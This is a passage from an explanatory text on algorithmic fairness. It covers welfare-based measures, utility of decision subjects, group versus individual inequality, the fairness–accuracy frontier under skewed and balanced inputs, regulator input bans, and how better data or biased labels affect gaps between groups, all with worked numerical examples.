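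Cousins tested malfare on the Adult dataset, training models to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. White people made up 85% of the data, and the ordinary model (p = 1) performed poorly for small and marginalised groups. As p rose to 32, training losses generally increased for white and Asian-Pacific Islander people and fell for everyone else. Losses fell first for Black people, who made up almost 10% of the data, while those for Native Americans, who made up under 1% and had even higher losses, fell sharply only at larger values of p. Results on new data generally improved too for groups with high losses, but the model overfitted the smallest groups, so part of their improvement in training didn't carry over.

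### Benefits that depend on the decision and the person

Malfare as calculated above still treats every error as equally harmful. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, instead assign a separate value to each combination of a decision and a person's true outcome. They call the result the utility of the decision subjects, the people whom the decisions affect. A group's utility is the average over its members:

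utility = sum over the four combinations of (share of the group × value of the combination)

The example is a new cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients serious side effects. The values are years of healthy life over the next year.

| | Would tolerate the drug | Would have serious side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0 | −0.8 |
| Not treated | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With these values, failing to treat someone who would tolerate the drug loses 0.4 of a healthy year, and so does treating someone who wouldn't. Because these two possible mistakes are equally harmful, higher accuracy for a group always means higher utility for that group.

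That is a coincidence of the numbers. Suppose the cancer is milder, so that a year without treatment lowers a patient's welfare by 0.2 instead of 0.4. Wrongly withholding treatment now loses 0.2, and wrongly giving it loses 0.6. Suppose also that there are 100 men and 100 women, that half of each group would tolerate the drug, and that a model is right about 80 people in each group. Its 20 mistakes about men all withhold the drug from someone who would tolerate it, while its 20 mistakes about women all give the drug to someone who wouldn't.

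| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, tolerate the drug | 30 | 50 |
| Treated, have side effects | 0 | 20 |
| Untreated, would have tolerated it | 20 | 0 |
| Untreated, would have had side effects | 50 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy years lost | 14 | 22 |

The model is equally accurate for women and men, but its mistakes cost women 12 healthy years and men 4. If nobody took the drug, each group would lose 20 years. The model therefore saves the men 6 years, while the women would be better off on average if the drug didn't exist.

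Fairness rules contain the same kind of assumptions. Baumann and colleagues show that each common parity rule corresponds to a particular idea of what counts as a benefit and who has a claim to it. The table applies their method to four rules.

| Rule | What counts as a benefit | Whose benefits it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | A correct decision | Everyone |
| Equal selection rates | A favourable decision | Everyone |
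| Equality of opportunity | A favourable decision | People who would succeed |
| Predictive parity | Turning out to succeed | People who got a favourable decision |

Equal selection rates would be a poor rule for the original drug. In the example, some minority patients are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials weren't representative. A hospital that treats everyone with a better than even chance of tolerating the drug will therefore treat fewer of them. To equalise the rates by treating more minority patients, it would have to choose people whom the drug harms on average.

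In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2023), Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues apply the approach to lending. They give an applicant +10 for a loan they repay, −5 for a loan they default on, −1 for a refusal if they would have repaid, and 0 for a refusal if they would have defaulted. A wrongful refusal therefore leaves the applicant 11 points worse off than the right decision would, and a wrongful loan leaves them 5 points worse off. For the bank, a wrongful loan is the worse mistake. In their example, a default costs it the whole loan, while a wrongful refusal costs it only the 10% interest. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, so it matches neither side's interests.

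The numbers are illustrative. Hertweck and colleagues would have experts and representatives of the applicants agree on the actual values. They note that only the relative sizes matter, so a developer can set one value to 0 and another to 1. This is true if the aim is to raise the mean, narrow the gap or help the worst-off group, but not for alpha-fairness, which depends on ratios and can't be used with negative numbers. Anyone who combines their method with alpha-fairness also has to justify where they put zero.

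One test of the framework used a German credit dataset to compare men and women who would repay a loan. The most profitable lending rule left women with lower utility than men. Under rules that were progressively better for whichever sex was worse off, the gap between the sexes didn't shrink steadily, so measuring only the gap would have missed some of the improvement.

This kind of utility covers only what people gain or lose from the decision, not how well their lives are going overall. A wealthy group that a model serves badly therefore counts as worse off. That may be right if the concern is discrimination by the model, but it's harder to defend if we're averse to inequality because a benefit does more good for people who have less.

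### Groups or individuals?

Group averages can conceal large differences between people in the same group. Heidari and colleagues avoid this by applying the veil of ignorance to individuals instead of groups. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, they give a defendant a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong prediction that they will reoffend, and 1.5 for a wrong prediction that they won't. They then raise each benefit to the power 1 − alpha, with alpha between 0 and 1, and average the results across all defendants.

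Inequality aversion between individuals can affect the ranking if benefit has three levels, but not if predictions are simply right or wrong. Without any aversion, sparing one harmless defendant a high-risk label adds as much to the score as wrongly clearing two people who go on to reoffend. At a power of 0.5, sparing the defendant adds more than twice as much as clearing the two people (1 against 0.45).

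The measure is highest when the model clears everyone, even if a perfect model is available, because it includes the interests of defendants but not those of possible victims. Heidari and colleagues use it as a constraint, looking for the model with the smallest loss among those whose average score is at least some minimum. They tested this on 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data and on 1,994 US communities, for which a model had to predict rates of violent crime.

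As the minimum rose, accuracy and inequality between individuals both fell. In the COMPAS data, the racial gap in wrongful high-risk predictions also fell, reaching zero once the model predicted low risk for everyone. In the crime predictions, however, the model met high minimums mainly by adding the same amount to every community's score. This raised everyone's benefit but left the gap between mostly white and mostly non-white communities about as large as at the start. A constraint on individual welfare can therefore narrow some gaps between groups, but it won't necessarily narrow all of them.

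Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, work out how inequality between groups relates to inequality between individuals. They use benefits of 0, 1 and 2 for a wrongly unfavourable, a correct and a wrongly favourable decision, and measure inequality with an index from economics:

I = variance of the benefits / (2 × mean²)

This index is the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within groups. The between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average benefit, and the within-group part is the rest.

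They illustrate the index with two classifiers, C1 and C2, applied to ten people in three groups. The totals below are theirs, and the split follows from their data.

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4 | 6 |
| Average benefit in each group | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Inequality between groups | 0.025 | 0 |
| Inequality within groups | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Replacing C1 with C2 would remove all inequality between the groups but raise total inequality by half. The smallest group has two members, and C2 is wrong about both. One gets a favourable decision they don't deserve and the other is denied one they do, so their average benefit is 1, the same as if both decisions had been correct.

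Speicher and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that, among classifiers that meet a required level of accuracy, the one with the least total inequality does not also have the least inequality between groups. Then choosing a classifier only to minimise inequality between groups must increase inequality within groups by more than it reduces inequality between them. They also saw the effect in the COMPAS data when they used an existing method to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously, and total inequality rose over part of the range.

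Inequality between groups was a small part of the total in these data. For one standard classifier, it peaked at about 0.01, while overall inequality peaked at nearly 0.6. A small gap between groups can still matter, because it means that some people faced worse odds from the start, whereas much of the inequality within groups may be bad luck. If everyone had an 80% chance of a correct decision and a 10% chance of each kind of mistake, there would be no gap between groups and no unfair difference in anyone's prospects, but the index would still be 0.1.

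Hertweck and colleagues defend the use of groups by arguing that discrimination concerns socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or gender. They would compare groups only if membership is a plausible cause of inequality. This makes it harder, though they concede not impossible, to meet a fairness rule by drawing convenient group boundaries. They also allow for combined groups such as Black women. Speicher and colleagues proved that dividing groups more finely in this way never reduces the measured inequality between them. Once every person is a separate group, inequality between groups is the same as inequality between individuals.

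### Expected and realised outcomes

If some inequality is due to luck, a planner has to decide whether to judge people's chances or their actual outcomes. To judge chances, the planner averages each person's possible outcomes and then applies the welfare function, which gives the welfare of expected outcomes. The planner can instead apply the function to everyone's outcomes in each possible case and then average the results, which gives the expected welfare of realised outcomes. The two methods give the same answer when the welfare function is the plain mean, but they can favour different choices when it is inequality-averse.

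Suppose two patients need a drug and there is only one dose. A full dose is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and half a dose is worth 0.4. The planner uses a generalised Gini function that gives the worse-off patient two-thirds of the weight.

| Policy | Welfare of expected outcomes | Expected welfare of realised outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the full dose | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Give each patient half | 0.40 | 0.40 |
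| Always give the dose to the same patient | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The coin toss is best if we compare expected outcomes, because each patient has an expected benefit of 0.5. If we compare realised outcomes, it is no better than always favouring the same patient, since one of them ends up with nothing either way. Many people would find the coin toss fairer than favouritism, which is a reason to look at expectations, but the patient who loses the toss still gets no benefit. Expectations seem a better guide when the same people face many similar decisions and their luck evens out.

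The accuracies in the four-model example are expected outcomes in this sense, because they describe a group member's chance of a correct prediction.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fairness requires measuring the welfare of expected outcomes. They take a system already trained by trial and error to maximise total reward, and adjust its choices so that it shares the reward more evenly, for instance between two endangered species. But their adjustment is designed to increase the expected welfare of realised outcomes, which they treat as equivalent. As the coin toss shows, the two can differ when results vary from one run to the next. With a generalised Gini function, the expected welfare of realised outcomes is never higher than the welfare of expected outcomes. Increasing the former therefore raises the guaranteed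 minimum for the latter, but the best policy for one may not be the best for the other.

In the species task, the adjusted systems kept the two populations more balanced than the originals did. The results were weaker in a task with four crops. One adjusted system's total reward rose from 700 to 804, but its reward from the worst-served crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. A system trained on the welfare function from the start got 52 from its worst-served crop and 483 in total.

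*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses realised outcomes to study how many questions an AI assistant should ask before it carries out a request. Each question takes the user some effort, and the assistant has to guess any preferences it hasn't asked about. An assistant that maximises average utility may do best to ask nothing and cater to the majority if most users have similar tastes.

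Suppose that half of all tourists want to visit two museums, the other half want to visit two restaurants, and the assistant plans two visits without asking. Two museums give one type of tourist a utility of 2 and the other 0, while one museum and one restaurant give everyone 1. Both plans have a mean utility of 1, but a planner who averages the square roots of realised utilities scores the mixed plan at 1 and the two museums at 0.71. Tossing a coin between two museums and two restaurants also scores 0.71. It gives every tourist an expected utility of 1, so it would tie with the mixed plan if the planner took the square roots of expected utilities instead. Park and colleagues prove that in their model the assistant never gains by choosing its answer at random, but this result depends on judging realised outcomes.

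They also tested the model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each question taking away 0.3 of the utility that one correct guess added. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility but favoured people with common tastes. At an inequality aversion of 5, the best number was nine, and at 10 it was best to ask about every kind. But in their theoretical model, where a question takes away as much utility as a correct guess adds, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to zero as inequality aversion increases. Whether users with unusual tastes get more chances to state them therefore depends on how much utility each question takes away, as well as on the planner's concern for equality.

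## When can a gap be closed only by making every group worse off?

In the four-model example, the developer could close the gap only by choosing Model 4, which is worse for both groups than any of the others. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Algorithm Design* when a better model with no gap exists. This depends mostly on the model's inputs, the information it uses about each person.

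### A frontier with three criteria

Liang and colleagues start from each group's error:

e_A = average loss over the members of group A, and likewise e_B for group B.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, as in the examples below, a group's error is its error rate.

The feasible set contains every pair of errors (e_A, e_B) that the developer can achieve with the available inputs. The developer can also choose between models at random, so every mixture of two achievable pairs is achievable too. For example, using Model 2 for a random half of the decisions and Model 3 for the rest would give errors of 6.5% for A and 19.5% for B.

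One pair dominates another if A's error, B's error and the gap are all no larger, and at least one of them is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates.

| Model | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Model 3 | 3% | 24% | 21 points |
| Model 4 | 26% | 26% | 0 points |

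The condition on the gap makes domination harder to achieve than an ordinary Pareto improvement. Model 3 is better than Model 1 for both groups, but it doesn't dominate Model 1 because its gap is one percentage point wider. A mixture that uses Model 3 for five decisions in seven and Model 2 for the other two does dominate Model 1, with errors of 5% and 21.4%. Nothing dominates Model 4, however bad it is, because every alternative has some gap. So the frontier runs from Model 3 to Model 2, as the Pareto frontier does, and then continues to Model 4.

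Liang and colleagues consider every way of ranking outcomes that puts a dominating pair above the pair it dominates. As before, the utilitarian choice is Model 3 and the Rawlsian (maximin) choice is Model 2. An egalitarian in their sense picks Model 4, because it has the smallest gap, and would use average error only to break ties. They take no position on which choice is right, but they note that some people do have egalitarian preferences. In a 2007 experiment by Fisman and colleagues, 31% of subjects had preferences that could lead them to choose a more equal division of money over one that made someone better off and no one worse off.

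They also proved that a simple family of scores is enough to trace out the whole frontier. Each score adds up three penalties, and the developer minimises the total:

γ_A × e_A + γ_B × e_B + γ_f × |e_A − e_B|

The weights on the two errors must be positive, and the weight on the gap can be zero or more. This is the "mean minus λ times the gap" formula again, with errors in place of accuracies. If all three weights are 1, the total is twice the larger error, which gives the Rawlsian choice. Only a heavier weight on the gap can lead the developer to choose a model beyond Model 2, towards Model 4. Such a choice never maximises a welfare function that obeys the Pareto principle.

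### Balanced and skewed inputs

On a chart with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical, the groups have equal errors along the diagonal. The two most important points are the ends of the Pareto frontier: the achievable pair of errors with the lowest error for A, and the achievable pair with the lowest error for B.

Inputs are group-skewed towards A if A has a lower error than B at A's best point and no higher an error than B at B's best point. Skew towards B is defined the same way with the groups swapped, and all other inputs are group-balanced. In most balanced cases, each group has the lower error at its own best point, so the two points lie on opposite sides of the diagonal.

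The four models are skewed towards A. Even Model 2, the best of them for B, leaves B five points behind.

By the main theorem, the fairness–accuracy frontier is the same as the Pareto frontier when inputs are balanced. When inputs are skewed towards A, it is the Pareto frontier plus the stretch of the feasible set's boundary from B's best point to the point with the smallest gap.

Suppose the developer finds another model, Model 5, with error rates of 20% for A and 10% for B. B's best point now lies across the diagonal, so the inputs are balanced. Using Model 2 for two-thirds of decisions and Model 5 for the other third gives both groups an error rate of 13.3%. This closes the gap at about half the error rate of Model 4, which is no longer on the frontier.

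The same thing happens whenever inputs are balanced. Take any model that allows a Pareto improvement, and suppose that group A has the lower error. The feasible set includes a point where B's error is equal to or lower than A's. Because mixtures are allowed, the developer can move toward that point and lower B's error without raising A's. This also narrows the gap, so another feasible model is better on both accuracy and equality.

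If inputs are skewed towards A, this argument fails at B's best point. A still has the lower error there, and B's error can't go any lower. To narrow the gap further, the developer has to raise A's error, and along the boundary B's error normally rises too, but more slowly. From Model 2 to Model 4, A's error rises by 16 points and B's by 11.

Leaving aside cases in which the smallest gap occurs at one group's own best point, a corollary establishes that inputs are skewed if and only if the frontier contains two outcomes, one of which is a Pareto improvement on the other but has a wider gap. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Political Economy* version, conclude that making a model less accurate for both groups in order to make it fairer can be justified when inputs are skewed, and only then. Here "justified" means only that somebody with preferences in their class would choose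 it, and the class includes people who would give up any amount of accuracy for a smaller gap. The conclusion for balanced inputs is much stronger, because not even those people have a reason to make both groups worse off.

Rawlsians and egalitarians disagree only when inputs are skewed. When inputs are balanced, both would choose the point where the Pareto frontier meets the diagonal, which is the 13.3% mixture in the example.

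### Which decisions change along the frontier

Another of their results describes the models on the frontier decision by decision. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients from each group and one test with three possible results.

| Test result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11 ill, 1 well | 8 ill, 4 well |
| Medium | 13 ill, 7 well | 5 ill, 15 well |
| Low | 2 ill, 66 well | 10 ill, 58 well |

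The hospital can't see which group a patient belongs to. It makes a mistake when it treats someone who is well or fails to treat someone who is ill. For patients with a medium result, the groups' interests conflict, because most of those in A are ill and most of those in B are well. For the other two results, the same decision is best for both groups.

| Rule | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Gap |
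|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high and medium results | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| Treat high results only | 16 | 19 | 3 |
| Treat a random half of the high results | 21 | 21 | 0 |

The rule in the top row is best for A. If the hospital then stops treating patients with medium results, it makes six more mistakes in A and ten fewer in B, so the two groups have an ordinary conflict of interests.

Now the hospital has run out of decisions on which the groups disagree. To close the last three points of the gap, it has to make some decisions that are wrong for both. Withholding treatment from everyone with a high result would add ten mistakes in A and only four in B, so it needs to do this to half of them. It turns away 12 patients at random, most of whom are ill. (Low results would be a worse place to look. Treating all of those patients would add 64 mistakes in A and 48 in B, which is a lot of harm for each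 point off the gap.)

Liang and colleagues proved that when the developer can use any rule, decisions always change in the same order across frontier models. Decisions on which the groups disagree change first, starting with those where B gains most for each mistake added in A. If the inputs are skewed, decisions on which the groups agree change next, starting with those that hurt A most relative to B.

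### When equality requires a coin toss

One example in the paper takes this to the limit. The model sees only a score that is either high or low, and following the score gives an error of 1/4 for one group and 1/3 for the other. Suppose that half of each group needs treatment, and let t be the share of high scorers who get treated minus the share of low scorers who do. Then

e_A = 1/2 − t/4 and e_B = 1/2 − t/6.

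If the hospital follows the score, t is 1 and the errors are 1/4 and 1/3. If it ignores the score, t is 0 and both errors are 1/2. Every other rule gives a pair of errors on the line through these two points, because the rule affects the errors only through t.

The gap is t/12 when t is positive, so it disappears only when t is 0. The hospital then has to decide whom to treat without using any information about the patients, for example by tossing a coin for each one or treating everybody.

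With 120 patients in each group, following the score leads to 30 mistakes in group A and 40 in group B. Tossing coins leads to 60 in each. This removes the difference of ten, but the hospital makes 50 more mistakes, 20 of them in the group that was already worse off.

Closing only part of the gap involves the same trade-off, since each point taken off the gap adds 2.5 points to average error anywhere along the line (with equally large groups). The developer would prefer the coin only if λ in the earlier formula were above 2.5. The formula matches the Rawlsian rule when λ is one half, so somebody who chooses the coin must care far more about the gap than about the worse-off group's error.

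### What makes inputs skewed

In two cases from the paper, a model predicts a number, such as next year's blood pressure, and the loss is the squared error.

Suppose inputs relate to outcomes differently in groups A and B, but outcomes are equally unpredictable in both once each group's best formula is known. These inputs are balanced. Each group's best formula fits the other group less well, so a developer can shift accuracy from one group to the other.

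Now suppose the same formula is right for both groups but B's outcomes scatter more widely around it, so the inputs are skewed towards A. No separate formula would help B, and the developer can only make the shared one worse, which may not even narrow the gap. Each group's error is the variance of its scatter plus the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the correct formula. If the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, any change to the model adds the same amount to both errors and leaves the gap unchanged.

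Skew is therefore a particular worry when the data describe one group more accurately. Liang and colleagues mention medical records that are more accurate for high-income patients, and research finding that SAT scores are more informative about the later college grades of high-income students than of low-income ones. They also tested two widely used healthcare datasets. One was skewed, and the other was balanced in an unusual way, with both groups' best points on the diagonal. Two datasets are too few to show which case is more common, and Liang and colleagues say it's hard to predict.

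### If the model knows who is in which group

So far the hospital has had to use one rule for every patient. If it can see each patient's group, it can treat patients with medium results in A but not in B. It then makes 10 mistakes in A and 19 in B, the fewest possible for each group.

The feasible set becomes a rectangle, because the hospital can now choose A's error and B's error separately. The corner with the lowest error for both groups is the only Pareto-efficient point. The fairness–accuracy frontier is a straight line from that corner to the diagonal, here from (10, 19) to (19, 19).

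The worse-off group, B, has its lowest achievable error everywhere on that line, so the points on it differ only in how many extra mistakes are made about A. Every step towards equality is levelling down in the strict sense, because it raises A's error without lowering B's.

When the hospital knows each patient's group, equality requires 19 mistakes in each group instead of 21. But whether knowing the group narrows the gap depends on what the hospital would otherwise have done. If it would have treated only high results, knowing the group prevents six mistakes in A and none in B, which widens the gap from 3 to 9. The gap narrows if it would have treated both high and medium results, because B then has ten fewer mistakes and A has no more. If A were 80% of the patients, a hospital that minimised total mistakes without knowing the group would treat both high and medium results, so the whole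 benefit of knowing it would go to the minority.

Developers can't always use this option. US law, for example, prohibits lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or gender.

### Should a regulator ban an input?

Regulators often control a model's inputs but not the model itself. Liang and colleagues suppose that a regulator, who may care about the gap, decides what information to release, and then a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy, such as a hospital or a university, chooses the rule. The regulator can withhold an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. In 1997, for example, UC Berkeley administrators tried to influence law school admissions by reporting applicants' test scores to the admissions committee only as ranges.

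With this tool, the regulator can bring about any outcome in the feasible set that the hospital likes at least as much as deciding with no information. For instance, to get 21 mistakes in each group, it could replace the test results with a recommendation to treat or not, and recommend treatment for a random half of the patients with high results. The hospital would do best to follow the recommendations, because most of the patients recommended for treatment are ill and most of the others are not.

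Banning group identity hurts every regulator, whatever their view of fairness, if the remaining inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has the lower error at its own best point. The result also requires that the accuracy-seeker prefers both of those points to having no information. With strictly balanced inputs, the worse-off group's error is above its minimum at every point on the frontier. A developer who can use group identity can lower that error without changing the other group's, which also narrows the gap. With Models 2, 3 and 5, the lowest equal error without group identity is 13.3%. With group identity, a developer could give B its best error of 10% and either hold A at 10% as well or let A have 3%.

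If inputs aren't strictly balanced, some regulators lose nothing from the ban. In the hospital example, a regulator might accept a gap of up to three mistakes per hundred patients and otherwise want as few mistakes as possible. That regulator ends up with 16 mistakes in A and 19 in B with or without group identity.

The effect of excluding other inputs, such as test scores, depends on whether the regulator may use group identity. If group identity is allowed, excluding any other input makes every regulator worse off, under the mild condition that, roughly, the input affects some decisions. If group identity is banned, as in US college admissions since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, excluding test scores can be the best policy for some regulators.

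Their example has two equally large groups, A and B, and half the people in each would succeed if admitted. The university sees only a test score. If it uses the score, it misjudges nobody in A and 40% of B. Without the score, it misjudges half of each group. Any partial information about the score would still help A more than B and leave some gap, so an egalitarian regulator bans the score.

The ban costs A 50 correct decisions per hundred applicants and B ten. Only a regulator who values a point off the gap at more than 0.75 points of average error would want it. And a regulator who could use group identity would have a better option, which is to blur A's scores until they too are right 60% of the time. That also removes the gap, and B keeps its ten correct decisions. (All this counts a wrong admission as a loss, although the applicant who gets in may disagree.)

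### Testing a real algorithm

These examples assume that everyone knows exactly how inputs relate to outcomes. In practice a regulator has only a sample, in which an alternative model may look better by chance. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed statistical tests that account for this sampling error.

Because the feasible set has no dents, it can be described by its support function, which gives how far the set extends in every direction. In the hospital example, if mistakes in A and B count equally, the lowest achievable total is 35, from treating only high results, so no feasible point lies below the line e_A + e_B = 35. If mistakes in A count three times as much, the best rule is to treat high and medium results, and no feasible point lies below the line 3e_A + e_B = 59. Repeating this for all possible weights, including negative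 ones, produces the complete outline.

For a given set of weights, the limit is easy to find. For each combination of inputs, the statistician estimates how much loss each decision would cause in each group and picks the decision with the lower weighted loss. Liu and Molinari prove that the estimated outline approaches the true one as the sample grows, and they work out how large the estimation error is likely to be.

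An existing algorithm can be tested by checking whether any achievable pair of error counts for the two groups would be an improvement. Suppose a hospital's current rule makes 20 mistakes in group A and 22 in group B. An improvement would need no more than 20 mistakes in A, no more than 22 in B, and a gap no wider than 2. Treating five-sixths of the patients with high results and nobody else gives 17.7 and 19.7, so the current rule isn't on the frontier. If a straight line separated all the improvements from everything achievable, the current rule would be on the frontier.

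Such a test could matter in court. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the business needs it. The challenger can still win by showing that another procedure would meet the same need with less harm to the group. Liu and Molinari take the existence of such an alternative to mean that the employer's algorithm is off the frontier. Their method can also test whether excluding an input is the best policy, and estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier.

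In a later version of the paper, Molinari and Liu (2025) applied the method to algorithms used in hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both more accurate and fairer. Those hospitals could close at least part of the gap while making fewer mistakes, without having to decide how much equality is worth.

### Two groups, fixed data and one measure of loss

The theory's limits affect how much weight to give a finding of "skewed". It compares two groups, and with three or more a developer would also have to decide how to combine several gaps into one. It takes the inputs as given, though collecting better data could move the entire feasible set. It assumes that a model is trained on the same population it serves. It also describes what is achievable, and a particular training method may fall short of that.

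The main model also uses the same loss to measure accuracy and fairness, and this can determine whether the two conflict. In the hospital example, the gap was a difference in mistakes. Suppose the hospital instead measured fairness by the share of each group that it treats. Twelve patients in each group have a high result, 20 have a medium one and 68 a low one, so any rule based on the test treats the same share of A as of B. There is then no gap to close, so fairness gives no reason to withhold treatment from a random half of the patients with high results.

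Liang and colleagues cover separate measures of accuracy and fairness in an appendix, and Liu, Molinari and Velez build their analysis around them in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). Each algorithm then has three coordinates: A's error, B's error and the difference between the groups on the chosen measure of fairness. Liu, Molinari and Velez give a statistically testable condition under which this larger frontier is the same as the Pareto frontier. If the condition fails, someone who values fairness may again prefer an algorithm that is less accurate than necessary for both groups.

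Their paper also deals with missing outcomes. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. Error rates based on the known cases can be misleading, for instance if most of the people refused bail would not have reoffended. When Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the error rate and fairness by the difference in favourable decisions, they can sometimes reach a conclusion without assuming anything about how the bank or court chose its cases. If the available data show that a yes-or-no algorithm is not on the frontier, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For other measures, they must assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest.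 This assumption may fail if a bank's loan officers also go by their impressions of applicants.

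## Can better data raise every group at once?

The fairness–accuracy frontier is defined for a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show how far new spending on data would move it. A developer who can't currently help one group without hurting another could still help both later by collecting more records, measuring new variables or correcting bad labels.

### Three sources of a gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

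error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded information doesn't fully determine the outcome. Bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the extra error from using a type of model that can't capture the pattern. Variance is the extra error from training on one particular sample, and it is usually larger when the sample is small. This sum is exact for squared error, and a version with adjusted weights holds for error rates. The gap is then

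gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

A richer model reduces bias, more samples reduce variance, and only new measurements reduce noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only by using new information or by adding bias or variance.

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay. It uses a separate model for each group, both of the same simple type, and has 1,000 records from group A and 200 from group B. Assume that each model's variance is 1,000 divided by its group's number of records, and that a richer model would remove the bias but double the variance. The table lists noise, bias and variance in that order, in squared days.

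| Investment | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 | 8 |
| Richer model | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 0 + 10 = 16 | 10 |
| 800 more records from B | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 4 |
| Richer model and 800 more records | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 0 + 2 = 8 | 2 |

The richer model makes predictions for B worse with only 200 records but better with 1,000. The last two points of the gap are noise, so the hospital needs a new measurement to remove them. If the hospital had required equal errors at the start, it would have had to raise A's error from 6 to 14.

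A new measurement won't necessarily narrow the gap. If it cut A's noise from 4 to 1 and B's from 6 to 5, A's error would fall to 3 and B's to 7. Both groups would be better off, but the gap would grow from 2 to 4.

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on the Adult census data. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the model made fewer mistakes of both kinds, and the gap between the shares of high-earning women and high-earning men it missed fell by 40%. But they estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. To find out what else to measure, they looked for occupations with large gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, so more detailed job categories might help. They also found that training separate models, as the hospital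 does, raised the error for both sexes, because each model had less data to learn from.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

More data won't help much if the labels, the outcomes that a model learns to predict, are unfair. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, 50 of them qualified. Past managers recorded A's applicants correctly but marked 20 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Measured against these records, a model that reproduces them is 100% accurate for both groups, although it rejects 20 qualified people in B. A model that classifies every applicant correctly is only 80% accurate for B by the same measure. Switching to the second model therefore appears to lower mean accuracy across the two groups by ten points, when it actually raises it by ten points, with all of the improvement in B.

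In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated this problem with the COMPAS data. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, chose a subset in which both groups reoffended at the same rate, and then corrupted some labels. Classifiers that favoured equal selection rates were less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the corrupted labels but more accurate on the true ones.

The result depends on the assumption that true outcomes are unrelated to group membership. When Wick and colleagues dropped this assumption, pushing for equal selection rates improved true accuracy only when the labels were badly biased, and reduced it when they were less biased. The training sample also has to be representative. When it included too few successful members of one group, two of the fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Even when both assumptions hold, equal selection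 rates don't guarantee accuracy. In the hiring example, an employer could equalize the rates by also rejecting 20 qualified people in A.

Real data with both biased and unbiased labels are rare. *ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of fairness methods, used one such dataset on school performance and also found that methods that did better on the usual trade-off did worse on the unbiased labels. Biased labels do more damage in some datasets than in others. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers labelled a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy. This caused no significant loss of accuracy when the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, because the model could learn the correct pattern from the other group. When the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell most for the mislabelled group.

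Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume the opposite, that the labels are right but the other information is less revealing for one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, so the exam distinguishes qualified from unqualified people less well in the second group. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people each have a standard deviation of 1.

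The most accurate cutoff for the privileged group is 2, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified members. For the other group it is 2.5, which rejects 6.7%. Equality of opportunity requires these two rates to be equal, so the other group's cutoff has to fall to 2.

| Rule for the less privileged group | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
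| Cutoff of 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Exam plus a second test | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

If the exam worked equally well for both groups, a cutoff of 2 would be the most accurate for each, and the trade-off would disappear. Dutta and colleagues proved that such "ideal" data always exist in their setting, and they would judge accuracy by those data. But the labels in this example are correct, so an employer who uses the lower cutoff today does hire more unqualified people. The second test is a more practical solution. Dutta and colleagues also proved that new information makes a group easier to classify only if it contains evidence about the outcome that the existing information lacks.

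### What equality has cost in practice

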